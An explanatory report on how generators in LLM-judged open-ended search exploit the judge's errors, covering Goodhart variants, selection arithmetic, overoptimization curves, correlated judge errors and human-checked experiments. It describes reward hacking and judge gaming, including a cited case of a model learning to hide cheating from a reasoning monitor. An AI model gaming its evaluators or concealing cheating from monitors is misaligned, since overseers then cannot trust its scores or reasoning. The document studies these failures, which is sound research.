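# How generators learn to exploit language models that judge what is interesting

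## How open-ended search uses a language model to judge what is interesting

Open-ended search is a family of automated methods that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. These may be training tasks for a robot, computer programs, stories, test questions or scientific hypotheses. Ordinary optimization measures every result against a target, such as the shortest route or the highest score in a game. Open-ended search has no such target, so it needs another way to decide which results are worth keeping. Since 2023, researchers have been using large language models to make that decision.

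In an open-ended search of this kind, a *generator*, usually a language model, proposes candidates. A *judge*, which is another language model or the same one with a different prompt, decides which candidates enter the *archive*, the stored set of earlier candidates that the generator uses to produce new ones. The search rewards whatever the judge approves of, but the judge can approve candidates that are not really new. The generator may therefore drift toward candidates with inflated descriptions, old ideas under new names and settings, or persuasive arguments for a proposal's importance.

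Science is the most ambitious application of open-ended search. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) gives three reasons for treating discovery as open-ended: the space of hypotheses is unbounded, goals shift as evidence comes in, and reframing a question is often as important as solving it. According to the survey, most current methods based on language models still assume a fixed objective.

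### Why newness is not enough

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for any fixed t, every artifact T is followed by some later artifact T′ that is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always reduces the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

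A television showing only static fails on novelty because, once the observer has learned that the noise is uniform, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer is surprised again, but the television fails on learnability because past channels don't help predict the next one.

Neither condition mentions interest. Hughes and colleagues account for it through the error measure ℓ, which reflects the features of an artifact that the observer has chosen to learn about. The whole difficulty then lies in choosing ℓ, because someone has to decide which differences between artifacts count. If the observer scores its predictions on the exact wording of a task, "collect wood" and "gather wood" are different artifacts, and a stream of synonyms can pass for discoveries. If it scores them on what a robot must do, the two are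 the same artifact.

In practice, the problem is too many dull tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that could rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations forever. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. These tasks are all new and learnable, so filtering by difficulty does not remove them.

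### Handing the judgement to a language model

Earlier researchers wrote measures of novelty or curiosity by hand. Zhang and colleagues review that work and find that optimizing such a measure consistently produces output that fits the measure but misses what its inventors wanted. They cite Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For instance, an agent rewarded for novelty may produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

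OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) instead prompts a language model to judge what is interesting. People write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that writing has already learned a good deal of human taste, including the parts that nobody has managed to put in a formula.

The main test was in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, mostly of the form "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. A baseline method picked tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. OMNI added a second step, which prompted GPT-3 with what the agent could already do and had it predict which other tasks were interesting. OMNI then multiplied the sampling weight of any task predicted to be boring by 0.001. Agents that sampled tasks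 uniformly learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, the baseline learned 9, and OMNI learned 14. Replacing GPT-3's predictions with a hand-built oracle made almost no difference. OMNI also kept its advantage when the boring tasks were synonyms of interesting ones, or two tasks joined by "and".

A language model can therefore recognize cosmetic variation, at least of this simple kind. But Zhang and colleagues wrote that list of tasks themselves, and no process had selected the synonyms for their ability to fool GPT-3. They expect any model to show pathologies once something optimizes against it, and they give the example of fine-tuning a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. Their conclusion nonetheless presents OMNI as mitigating the problems with hand-written measures. The two statements are consistent if the claim is that a language model measures interest better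 than a formula does and takes longer to break under optimization. The Crafter experiments support the first part of that claim but don't test the second.

### One turn of the loop

A search that invents its own candidates is a different matter from one that filters a list. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, built such a search on MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that keeps its archive as a grid. Each axis of the grid is a way in which candidates can differ, and each cell holds the best candidate so far of its kind. One of their domains is the short story about a spy and a politician. One axis runs from romance to horror, the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. A turn of the loop goes like this:

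1. The algorithm picks a story from the archive at random. This is the parent.
2. It places the parent in a prompt as an example, and the generator continues the pattern with a new story.
3. The judge reads the new story and answers short questions. Is this a high-quality story about a spy and a politician, yes or no? Is it romance or horror? Does it end happily? The score comes from the log-probabilities of the possible answers, so a confident "yes" outranks a hesitant one.
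4. The answers about genre and ending assign the story to a cell. If the cell is empty, the story moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the story with the higher quality score stays and the algorithm discards the other.

The archive begins with output modelled on three hand-chosen examples, and each run lasts 2,000 iterations. (Human raters agreed reasonably well with the judge; the details belong with the other search experiments.)

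The judge both rates a story's quality and classifies its kind, and an error in either can let in a story that doesn't belong. It can overrate a mediocre story, which then replaces a better one. It may also classify a romance with many graveyard scenes as horror, filling a cell that has no real horror story yet and making the grid seem to cover more kinds of story than it does.

Other designs change step 4. Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a target model misbehave, has the judge choose between candidates instead of scoring each one, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Rainbow Teaming also filters out children too similar to their parents, to keep the prompts' wording varied. This filter compares wording, so a thorough paraphrase of the same attack could pass it.

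### Checking a candidate against its neighbours

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive that grows freely, without the axes that somebody must choose in advance for a grid. A language model judges whether a new task is interesting given the tasks already in the archive.

At two points, that system uses a language model to judge what is interesting. It first shows the generator a handful of related tasks, some that the agent learned and some that it failed, and prompts it for the next task that is both learnable and interesting. Another model call turns the proposal into code for a simulated world. A separate judge then compares the task with its most similar predecessors and discards it if it adds nothing. A robot trains on the tasks that survive. Faldor and colleagues liken the two steps to a researcher who takes inspiration from a few papers and afterwards checks the wider literature. They include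 the second check because the whole archive would not fit in the generator's prompt and because models often find it easier to recognize a good solution than to produce one.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use the same kind of check to map what a language model can and cannot do. One model, the "scientist" (the generator, in the terms used here), invents tests for another, the "subject". It writes each test as a small Python program, along with a name, a description, the capability being tested and an estimate of how hard a human would find it. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, finds the five nearest tests in the archive. GPT-4o then compares the new test with these five and judges whether it is "interestingly new". Its instructions suggest considering the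 novelty of the subject area, the difficulty, the capabilities measured and whether the subject succeeded. It reasons briefly and answers yes or no.

When GPT-4o served as scientist, subject and judge, 1,330 of 5,000 proposals passed, about 27 per cent. The people Lu and colleagues surveyed found 92.2 per cent of the tests clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic marking of the subject's answers. Lu and colleagues did not ask them whether the tests were new.

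That omission matters for one of their comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the scientist model and GPT-4o remained the judge, 2,873 tests passed in the same number of rounds, more than twice as many as before. Lu and colleagues describe Sonnet's tests as more abstract, interdisciplinary and creative, with themes such as quantum-inspired biology and synesthesia-based reasoning. They may well be right, but GPT-4o may also rate such themes as new more readily than another logic puzzle, regardless of what the tests require the subject model to do. The number of passes can't show which explanation is correct.

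Programs need the same sort of check. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reproduces a prompt from Lange and colleagues (2026) for a judge that compares two pieces of code. The judge must look for changes in algorithm, structure or function, and must ignore renamed variables, formatting and comments, so that cosmetic changes don't count. A change of hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a program, also counts if it could alter performance, which is true of almost any such change.

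### What the generator and the judge see of each other

How much a generator can sway a judge with claims about its output depends on what the judge reads. In the loop of Bradley and colleagues, the judge reads only the story, so any appeal to the judge must be in the story itself. In OMNI-EPIC, the judge reads a task's description and its code, which may not match. Faldor and colleagues print in full one task, a construction-site clean-up, whose description includes a bulldozer pushing piles of dirt, an excavator swinging its arm and bucket, and a robot that picks up debris one piece at a time. In the code, there is no dirt, the excavator is a sphere moving in a circle, and a piece of debris counts as picked up when the robot touches it. Nothing suggests that pressure from the judge caused this mismatch. Language models often write code that does less than their descriptions say, but a judge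 that relies on the description will still overrate the task.

Automated Capability Discovery adds a title and a claimed capability, and the generator's wording also influences which earlier tests the judge sees. The system retrieves the five neighbours by embedding a text that includes the name, description, claimed capability and difficulty estimate, all written by the generator. A familiar puzzle with an unusual name may therefore be compared with unusual tests and seem new beside them, while the tests it most resembles are elsewhere in the archive. A generator could exploit this, but Lu and colleagues' pass counts don't show whether it made a difference.

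Research agents give the generator the most opportunity to influence the judge through how it describes its own work. A research idea often reaches the judge as a title, a summary, a claimed contribution and a plan for experiments that nobody has run, so the judge has only the generator's description to assess. Later the agent may submit a whole paper, as the AI Scientist does to its automated reviewer. The paper includes results, but the generator still chooses how to present them.

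The generator also receives information about the judge's decisions. In the loops of Bradley and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, it sees surviving examples. The judge in Automated Capability Discovery writes out its reasoning, but the prompts for the next test don't include it. Other methods do pass the reasoning on. In self-refinement, which Bradley and colleagues discuss as a related technique, a model evaluates a draft and then uses that evaluation to improve it. A surviving example shows only that something about it was acceptable, and a score adds how acceptable it was. A generator can use a rationale such as "the link to biology makes this original" as an instruction for its next attempt.

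### Where optimization pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours candidates that the judge scores highly. It comes from selection, feedback in the prompt, and training.

If a system generates a thousand candidates and keeps the ten that the judge scores highest, those ten will tend to include some that the judge overrates, even if the generator gets no feedback and learns nothing. The share of candidates rejected gives a rough idea of how strong this selection effect is. In one short OMNI-EPIC run, the second check rejected one of 23 tasks. In Automated Capability Discovery, with GPT-4o in all roles, the judge rejected nearly three quarters of the candidates. MAP-Elites spreads the competition across cells, since a new story has to beat only the one already in its own cell.

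Putting scores, reasons or surviving examples in the generator's prompt changes what it writes next but not its weights, so the effect disappears if someone clears the prompt. Surviving examples still carry selection from one round to the next, because a flourish that got one candidate selected becomes part of the pattern for its descendants.

Training goes further by using the judge's verdict as a reward. An algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to earn more reward, and the resulting habits can persist even when the prompt never mentions the judge. The warning from Zhang and colleagues about fine-tuning a generator concerns this kind of training. OMNI-EPIC trains robots on the tasks that pass, but does not train the model that proposes them. The loops of Bradley and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues likewise rely on selection and examples in the prompt.

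### Exploitation and ordinary error

A generator is exploiting its judge if the judge's average score for what the search keeps (J) rises while an independent measure (M) stays flat or falls, either under stronger search pressure or later in a run. M is a check that the loop does not optimize, such as blind human ratings, a separate judge or an exact test. The generator doesn't have to intend this or understand anything about its judge, because selection alone can produce the pattern. If both measures rise but J rises faster, the judge is becoming a worse guide, but this does not count as exploitation because M is still improving.

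Language models make errors as judges even when no generator is optimized against them. The model that graded open-ended answers for Lu and colleagues erred more often by passing wrong answers than by failing right ones, and it agreed with people less on the hardest questions, although nobody had optimized the answers against it. A generator might come to exploit such errors, but their existence does not show that any generator has done so. Similarly, GPT-3's near-oracle performance in Crafter is little evidence of how well it would judge candidates that had survived a thousand rounds of its own verdicts.

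The test is valid only if M is independent. Hughes and colleagues therefore require that the observer's error measure be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, make up better ones and declare the system open-ended. The rule prevents this cheating by the observer, but it doesn't stop the system from learning to exploit the judge, and keeping the judge fixed gives the system a constant target to optimize against.

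OMNI-EPIC shows how hard it is to measure progress independently of a model's judgment of what is interesting. Faldor and colleagues count the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solves, and that a foundation model calls interesting given the tasks already solved. The count rose throughout their runs and was higher than for a version of the system with no request for interesting tasks. But the system also chooses tasks by asking a language model much the same question as the last criterion, so a mistake shared by the two judgments would raise the count. Their other measure, the spread of tasks in an embedding space, doesn't require a model to judge interestingness. However, it embeds the generator's description of each task together with the code, so a change in wording can increase the distance between two similar tasks.

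## Why selecting on a judge's score rewards the judge's mistakes

Search algorithms were exploiting flawed measures long before language models served as judges. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. Karl Sims (1994) bred virtual creatures for their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs that walk, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because a falling body moves fast. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by breeding variants of them, compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores. To stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, a researcher named Ofria tested each mutant in isolation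 and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs.

Variation and selection were enough for these systems to pass their tests without understanding them. Both are also present in a loop that keeps whatever a language model labels as new.

### Four ways for a score to come apart from novelty

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind this collapse. In their model, a regulator cannot see the true goal and keeps whatever scores above a threshold on a stand-in measure. In a search scored by a language model, the goal is real novelty, the measure is the model's score,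 and the regulator is whoever designed the search.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. If a score is real novelty plus random error, a high score is evidence of both high novelty and a large error in the proposal's favour. The top of a judge's list therefore tends to include proposals that the judge overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

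*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. The measure may always have been too simple. For example, a judge might have learned from published abstracts that new work tends to use dense technical language, and a search can then produce text denser than any human-written abstract. The relationship between measure and goal may also change. While an archive is young, a task on a new subject usually brings a new idea, but once the archive covers most subjects, changing the subject more often changes only the setting.

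*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's intervention. Suppose people who read across several fields tend to have new ideas and to use vocabulary from those fields. The vocabulary is then a fair sign of novelty. If the designer instructs the generator to use such vocabulary, it appears without the wide reading that made it informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. In the standard example, a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A generator that is rewarded for every "new" task might split one idea into five tasks, or answer the judge's usual objections in advance without improving the idea.

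The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad, and doubts that the original law was about regressional effects at all. A commenter on another post, *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, adds that many of the cases from digital evolution involve measures that were badly chosen even for typical candidates. For a judged search, the most important distinction is between ordinary noise and everything else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, because one can reduce a high score by the amount probably due to luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the search grows.

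### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose a candidate's score is its real novelty plus the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator produces a batch of candidates, and the search keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates in the batch | Average score of the winner | Its average real novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
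| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winner's score is error, whatever the size of the batch. In general, true value accounts for a share of the excess score equal to Var(novelty) / (Var(novelty) + Var(error)), a rule that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives for this kind of model. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is usually the one who most overestimated the item. Still, a larger search finds a more novel candidate. Halving every score would make the estimates right on average, but the same candidate would win.

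Now suppose 1 per cent of candidates use a trick, such as a grand claim about where the idea comes from. The trick adds 4 to the judge's score but lowers real novelty by 1, because the claim replaces some of the substance. The score also reflects this loss, so its net gain is 3. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten of these. The highest-scoring of the ten averages 5.2, against 4.6 for the highest-scoring ordinary candidate. The real novelty of that top trick candidate is only about 0.1.

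The trick wins about 73 per cent of these 1,000-candidate searches. Across all of them, the average winner scores 5.3 and has a real novelty of about 0.8. In a batch of 100 where one candidate uses the trick, the winner scores 3.9 and has a real novelty of 1.0. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 therefore raises the judge's score but lowers real novelty, which is exploitation even though the generator has learned nothing.

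If all 1,000 candidates use the trick, the outcome improves because the trick no longer separates them. The judge's ranking depends on novelty and noise again, and the winner's real novelty is 2.3 − 1 = 1.3. The trick does more damage while it is rare, because using it then affects a candidate's rank more than novelty does. The outcome improves only if the trick has a fixed size. If candidates can keep adding grand claims, selection keeps favouring those that make more of them.

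Normally distributed errors also do unusually little harm, because very large ones almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of selection depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If the errors are normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates weakens extremely slowly as selection tightens. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm. The paper's results suggest that, in the power-law case, selection on a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal should be no stricter than the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, compared with 0.71 for the judge in the worked example.

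*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the candidates that pass the threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. A search under those conditions would end up with candidates no newer, on average, than ones picked at random. Both results assume that the error is independent of the goal, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worse case without that assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that does not require independence. Such a formalisation may well be necessary for a novelty judge, if the same habits that make a proposal derivative also make it sound original.

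### What makes a measure hackable

A trick works only if the judge ranks some worse candidate above some better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a formal definition. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write the value of a policy as the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

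V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, then improving a policy by one reward can never make it worse by the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving things out is sometimes harmless, and they suggest as a rule of thumb that the omitted details together should matter less than any single detail the reward includes.

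They then prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A judge that gives everything the same score is safe to optimize but useless. For finite sets of policies, however, nontrivial unhackable pairs always exist.

By this standard, practically any judge of novelty is hackable, since ranking a single pair of proposals in the wrong order is enough. Skalse and colleagues call the definition conservative because it covers what could go wrong on some path of improvement and makes no assumption about which path a search will take. Exploitation in a running loop also requires the search to reach the misranked candidates and prefer them.

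### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimize against a learned judge before the true score falls. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a large reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They called this the gold model and used its labels on about 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy corresponds to the judge in this report, the gold model to the independent measure, and the language model to the generator.

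They applied pressure by two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the worked example. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to earn a higher proxy score. For both, they tracked a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly: about 6 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. The gold scores fitted two simple formulas, with constants α and β that differ by method:

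- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each curve rises and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held in a new experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves fell more gently. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

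The fall shows that the proxy is not simply the true score plus independent normal noise. If it were, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as real novelty does in the worked example before the trick appears. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

Other curves are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four: as selection increases, true reward may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The paper uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point after which more selection lowers true reward. Finding that point requires some access to the true reward, which an open-ended search lacks.

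These curves may not fully apply to judged novelty. The gold standard was a model, so the experiment missed any errors it shared with the proxies. The proxies were small networks trained to output a number, not large models instructed to look for interesting ideas. The answers responded to ordinary user requests, and their quality, unlike novelty, does not depend on what came before.

### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

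In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group results like these under their proxy compression hypothesis, which explains reward hacking by the interaction of three forces.

*Compression* comes from reducing a rich goal to a simple signal. An evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, and Wang and colleagues call such a set of behaviours an equivalence class. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated one that receive the same mark. For a judge that answers "new" or "not new", a new kind of task and a well-disguised old one may belong to the same class. *Amplification* is the pressure that moves a generator toward the members of a class that are easiest to produce. Disguising an old task usually takes less work than inventing a new one, so the disguised tasks multiply. *Co-adaptation* occurs when designers repair the evaluator and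 optimization resumes against the repaired version. Wang and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which a monitor detected a model cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. When training began to reward the model for satisfying the monitor, it learned to cheat without showing it in its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also describe levels of exploitation that rise with a model's ability: padding and flattery, then fabricated reasoning, then manipulation of the judge, and finally manipulation of the test environment. Inflated self-descriptions resemble the lowest level, while persuasive framing can amount to manipulating the judge. Cosmetic variation directly uses equivalence classes.

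The hypothesis is a way to organize evidence rather than a source of predictions, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, qualifies it. Compression alone does not imply hacking, because a single number can preserve exactly the ordering that a task needs. For example, a judge that adds the same constant to every correct score still picks the right winner. Hacking can occur when the judge's errors favour behaviour that the optimizer can reach. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the system's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

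Wahi also separates co-adaptation from two simpler processes. In one, selection concentrates a fixed generator's output on the judge's errors. In the other, the generator's prompt or weights adapt to a judge that stays the same. The loops of Zhang, Bradley, Faldor, Lu and their colleagues all keep the judge's weights fixed during a run, so they don't involve co-adaptation in the strict sense. In a novelty search, however, the judge's verdicts can still change.

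### What is special about novelty

Most of this theory assumes a fixed goal, such as summarizing a document, where a good summary is still good after somebody writes another one. But a new idea stops being new once the archive contains it, so every admission changes what the next candidate must differ from. A test of the judge against human opinion at the start of a run may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy ten thousand candidates later, when only subtle differences remain.

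Suppose that, in the worked example, the archive fills up and the variance of real novelty among candidates falls from 1 to 0.25, while the variance of the judge's error stays at 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates still scores 3.6, but its real novelty is only 0.7. Although the judge has become no worse, its error now accounts for four fifths of the score instead of half.

A growing archive can also weaken a trick. Once the archive contains twenty tests with a quantum theme, a judge shown several of them beside the twenty-first may reject it as a repeat. This helps against tricks that show in a test's content, such as a repeated theme, but does little against claims of importance, because the generator can word them differently each time.

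The judge also sees only a small part of the archive. In Automated Capability Discovery, the five neighbours it reads made up less than 0.5 per cent of the archive by the end of the run with GPT-4o in every role, so the closest precedent could easily be missing. This is a plain case of the restricted context windows that Wang and colleagues list among the causes of compression. The generator's wording also helps determine which neighbours the judge sees, so the resulting errors are not random.

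Finally, when the judge wrongly calls an idea new, no later test in the loop exposes the mistake. By contrast, Sims could see his creatures fall over, and a sorting program can be tested on a list. Training a robot on a task in OMNI-EPIC tests whether the robot can learn it, but a disguised repeat easily passes that test. Once admitted, the repeat becomes a parent or an example for later candidates, and the judge treats it as part of the record of what has been done. Someone outside the loop could find the older idea by searching the literature, but the loop has only the same judge to check whether the idea is new.

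### When generator and judge share a model

The calculations so far treat the judge's errors as unrelated to what the generator tends to propose. That assumption is doubtful when both run on the same model. Suppose the model's training left out an old result in soil chemistry. As generator, the model may offer the result as a discovery, since nothing it has learned marks the idea as old. As judge, it has the same gap and lets the idea through. Taste may work the same way: the phrasing a model produces when a prompt demands originality is probably phrasing that it associates with originality. In the terms of the worked example, tricks could start well above 1 per cent without any selection at all. (An experiment in which one model both revises and scores essays bears on this, and belongs with the other revision experiments.)

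Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking the others against its answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own family.

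A judge from another company may therefore be less independent than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on RewardBench, a benchmark where they pick the better of two answers. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, about the same as for several of Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a smaller open-weight one. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were still more strongly correlated than those of the open-weight judges. The Gemini judges differed little from the open-weight ones (0.32 against 0.29). The experiment does not identify a cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type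 of judge. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions, and assumptions common to the training of both, but its data cannot separate them. Shared errors also limit how much averaging over several judges can help.

These experiments tested questions with known answers, preferences between two responses, and rubric scores, but not judgments of novelty. Models' errors about novelty are probably at least as similar as their errors on these tasks, because whether a model judges an idea to be new depends so much on what it happens to know.

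### How often tricks arise and how fast they spread

The theory doesn't give the two quantities that most affect the outcome for a particular generator and judge. One is the share of candidates that use a trick before any selection. Wahi notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how probable the exploit is and how many candidates are drawn. A batch of 1,000 will almost always contain the trick if one candidate in 100 uses it, but only about a tenth of the time if one in 10,000 does.

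The other quantity is how fast the trick spreads. In this version of the worked example, the best-scoring tenth of each generation become the parents of the next, and each child gets fresh draws of novelty and error. If every child inherits its parent's trick, the share of parents with the trick rises from 1 per cent to 8, then to 54, then to more than 99, in three rounds. If only half the children of parents with the trick inherit it, the share among all children is about 41 per cent after three rounds and cannot rise much above half. A generator that copies the style of its examples closely would be nearer the first case, and one that takes only their subject matter would be nearer the second. A grid archive would slow the spread further, because candidates compete separately in each cell.

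It is also unclear whether more capable generators find more tricks. Gao and colleagues expected a larger language model to overoptimize its proxy sooner, but found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only those two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, and considered neither capable of actively manipulating a judge. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

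## Search and revision experiments checked against people or separate judges

Several groups have used a judge to guide a search or a series of revisions, then assessed the results another way. None of these experiments changed the generator's weights, so any drift toward the judge's preferences had to come from selection or from text in the prompt.

Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as infallible. This advice applies to these studies because their checks range from paid readers using the judge's rubric to a panel of models that included the judge.

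### Human ratings at the end of a search

The earliest study is *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, by Bradley, Dai and colleagues. They ran their search for 2,000 iterations with each of five random seeds, on the spy-and-politician stories and on short opinion pieces about eating vegetables. They compared it with four simpler methods that started from the same hand-written examples. Two sampled texts from a prompt without searching, one with the examples in a fixed order and the other with them shuffled. The third, random search, added every new text to the pool of examples. The fourth kept only the 100 texts that the judge rated highest for quality, whatever their kind.

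Six people then rated a sample of the finished texts. The sample had five texts for each method and task, taken from across the archive of the run with the median score. Two raters scored each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as romance, horror or neither. The raters worked blind, but all six were co-authors of the paper or colleagues.

| Method | Human quality rating | Human score for quality and variety together | Rater and judge chose the same category |
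|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 | 80% |
| Shuffled prompt, no search | 3.50 | 0.696 | 70% |
| Random search | 3.30 | 0.606 | 73% |
| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 | 63% |
| Full method | 3.90 | 0.772 | 83% |

The full method clearly beat the other four on the judge's scores, which add up the best quality found in each cell of the archive. It had no such lead in the human scores, where the fixed prompt, which used no search, was level with it on the combined score and slightly ahead on quality. Differences between the two measures may partly explain this. The judge's total covers 20 cells, while the raters saw five texts and sorted them into three categories, so they could have missed some real variety. But nothing in their ratings suggests that 2,000 rounds of search made the texts better than the fixed prompt's.

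The judge and the raters agreed least often about texts from the quality-only search, which put all its pressure on one score. This fits the selection arithmetic but is weak evidence for it, because the agreement concerns a text's category, which that search did not select on. Each percentage also rests on only 15 texts with two ratings apiece, so the difference between 63 and 83 per cent is six labels out of 30. The two raters agreed with each other a little less often about the quality-only texts too (73 per cent of the time, against 80 for the full method), so some of those texts may have been hard to classify.

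Bradley and colleagues found a more direct sign that the judge's highest scores were unreliable. Across the methods, human quality ratings rose with the judge's score up to 0.995, but between 0.995 and 1 the relationship disappeared. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that pushed the judge's score close to 1 without impressing human readers.

A saturated scale could also explain this result. Once the judge's probability of answering "yes" is nearly 1, the remaining differences may carry no information, because any noisy measure loses its correlation with the truth within a narrow enough range. Human ratings of texts from early and late in the same run would help distinguish exploitation from saturation, as would firm evidence that people liked texts scoring above 0.995 less than those just below. But the raters saw only texts from the end of a run, and the paper describes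 the drop above 0.995 only as a "maybe".

### What the judge's score missed

In a clearer case, Bradley and colleagues dropped the hand-written examples used to start the search and let the generator write its own first texts. The judge's totals stayed within the margin of error, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23 and the combined human score fell from 0.77 to 0.38.

This comparison of two searches shows that a search can reach about the same score with much worse texts. It doesn't strictly show the judge's score rising while quality falls, which would require comparing two moments in one search. Bradley and colleagues think that, without human examples to constrain it, the search evolved unusual texts that scored well with the judge. A version that replaced only one example in the prompt at a time recovered part of the loss, with an average rating of 2.80.

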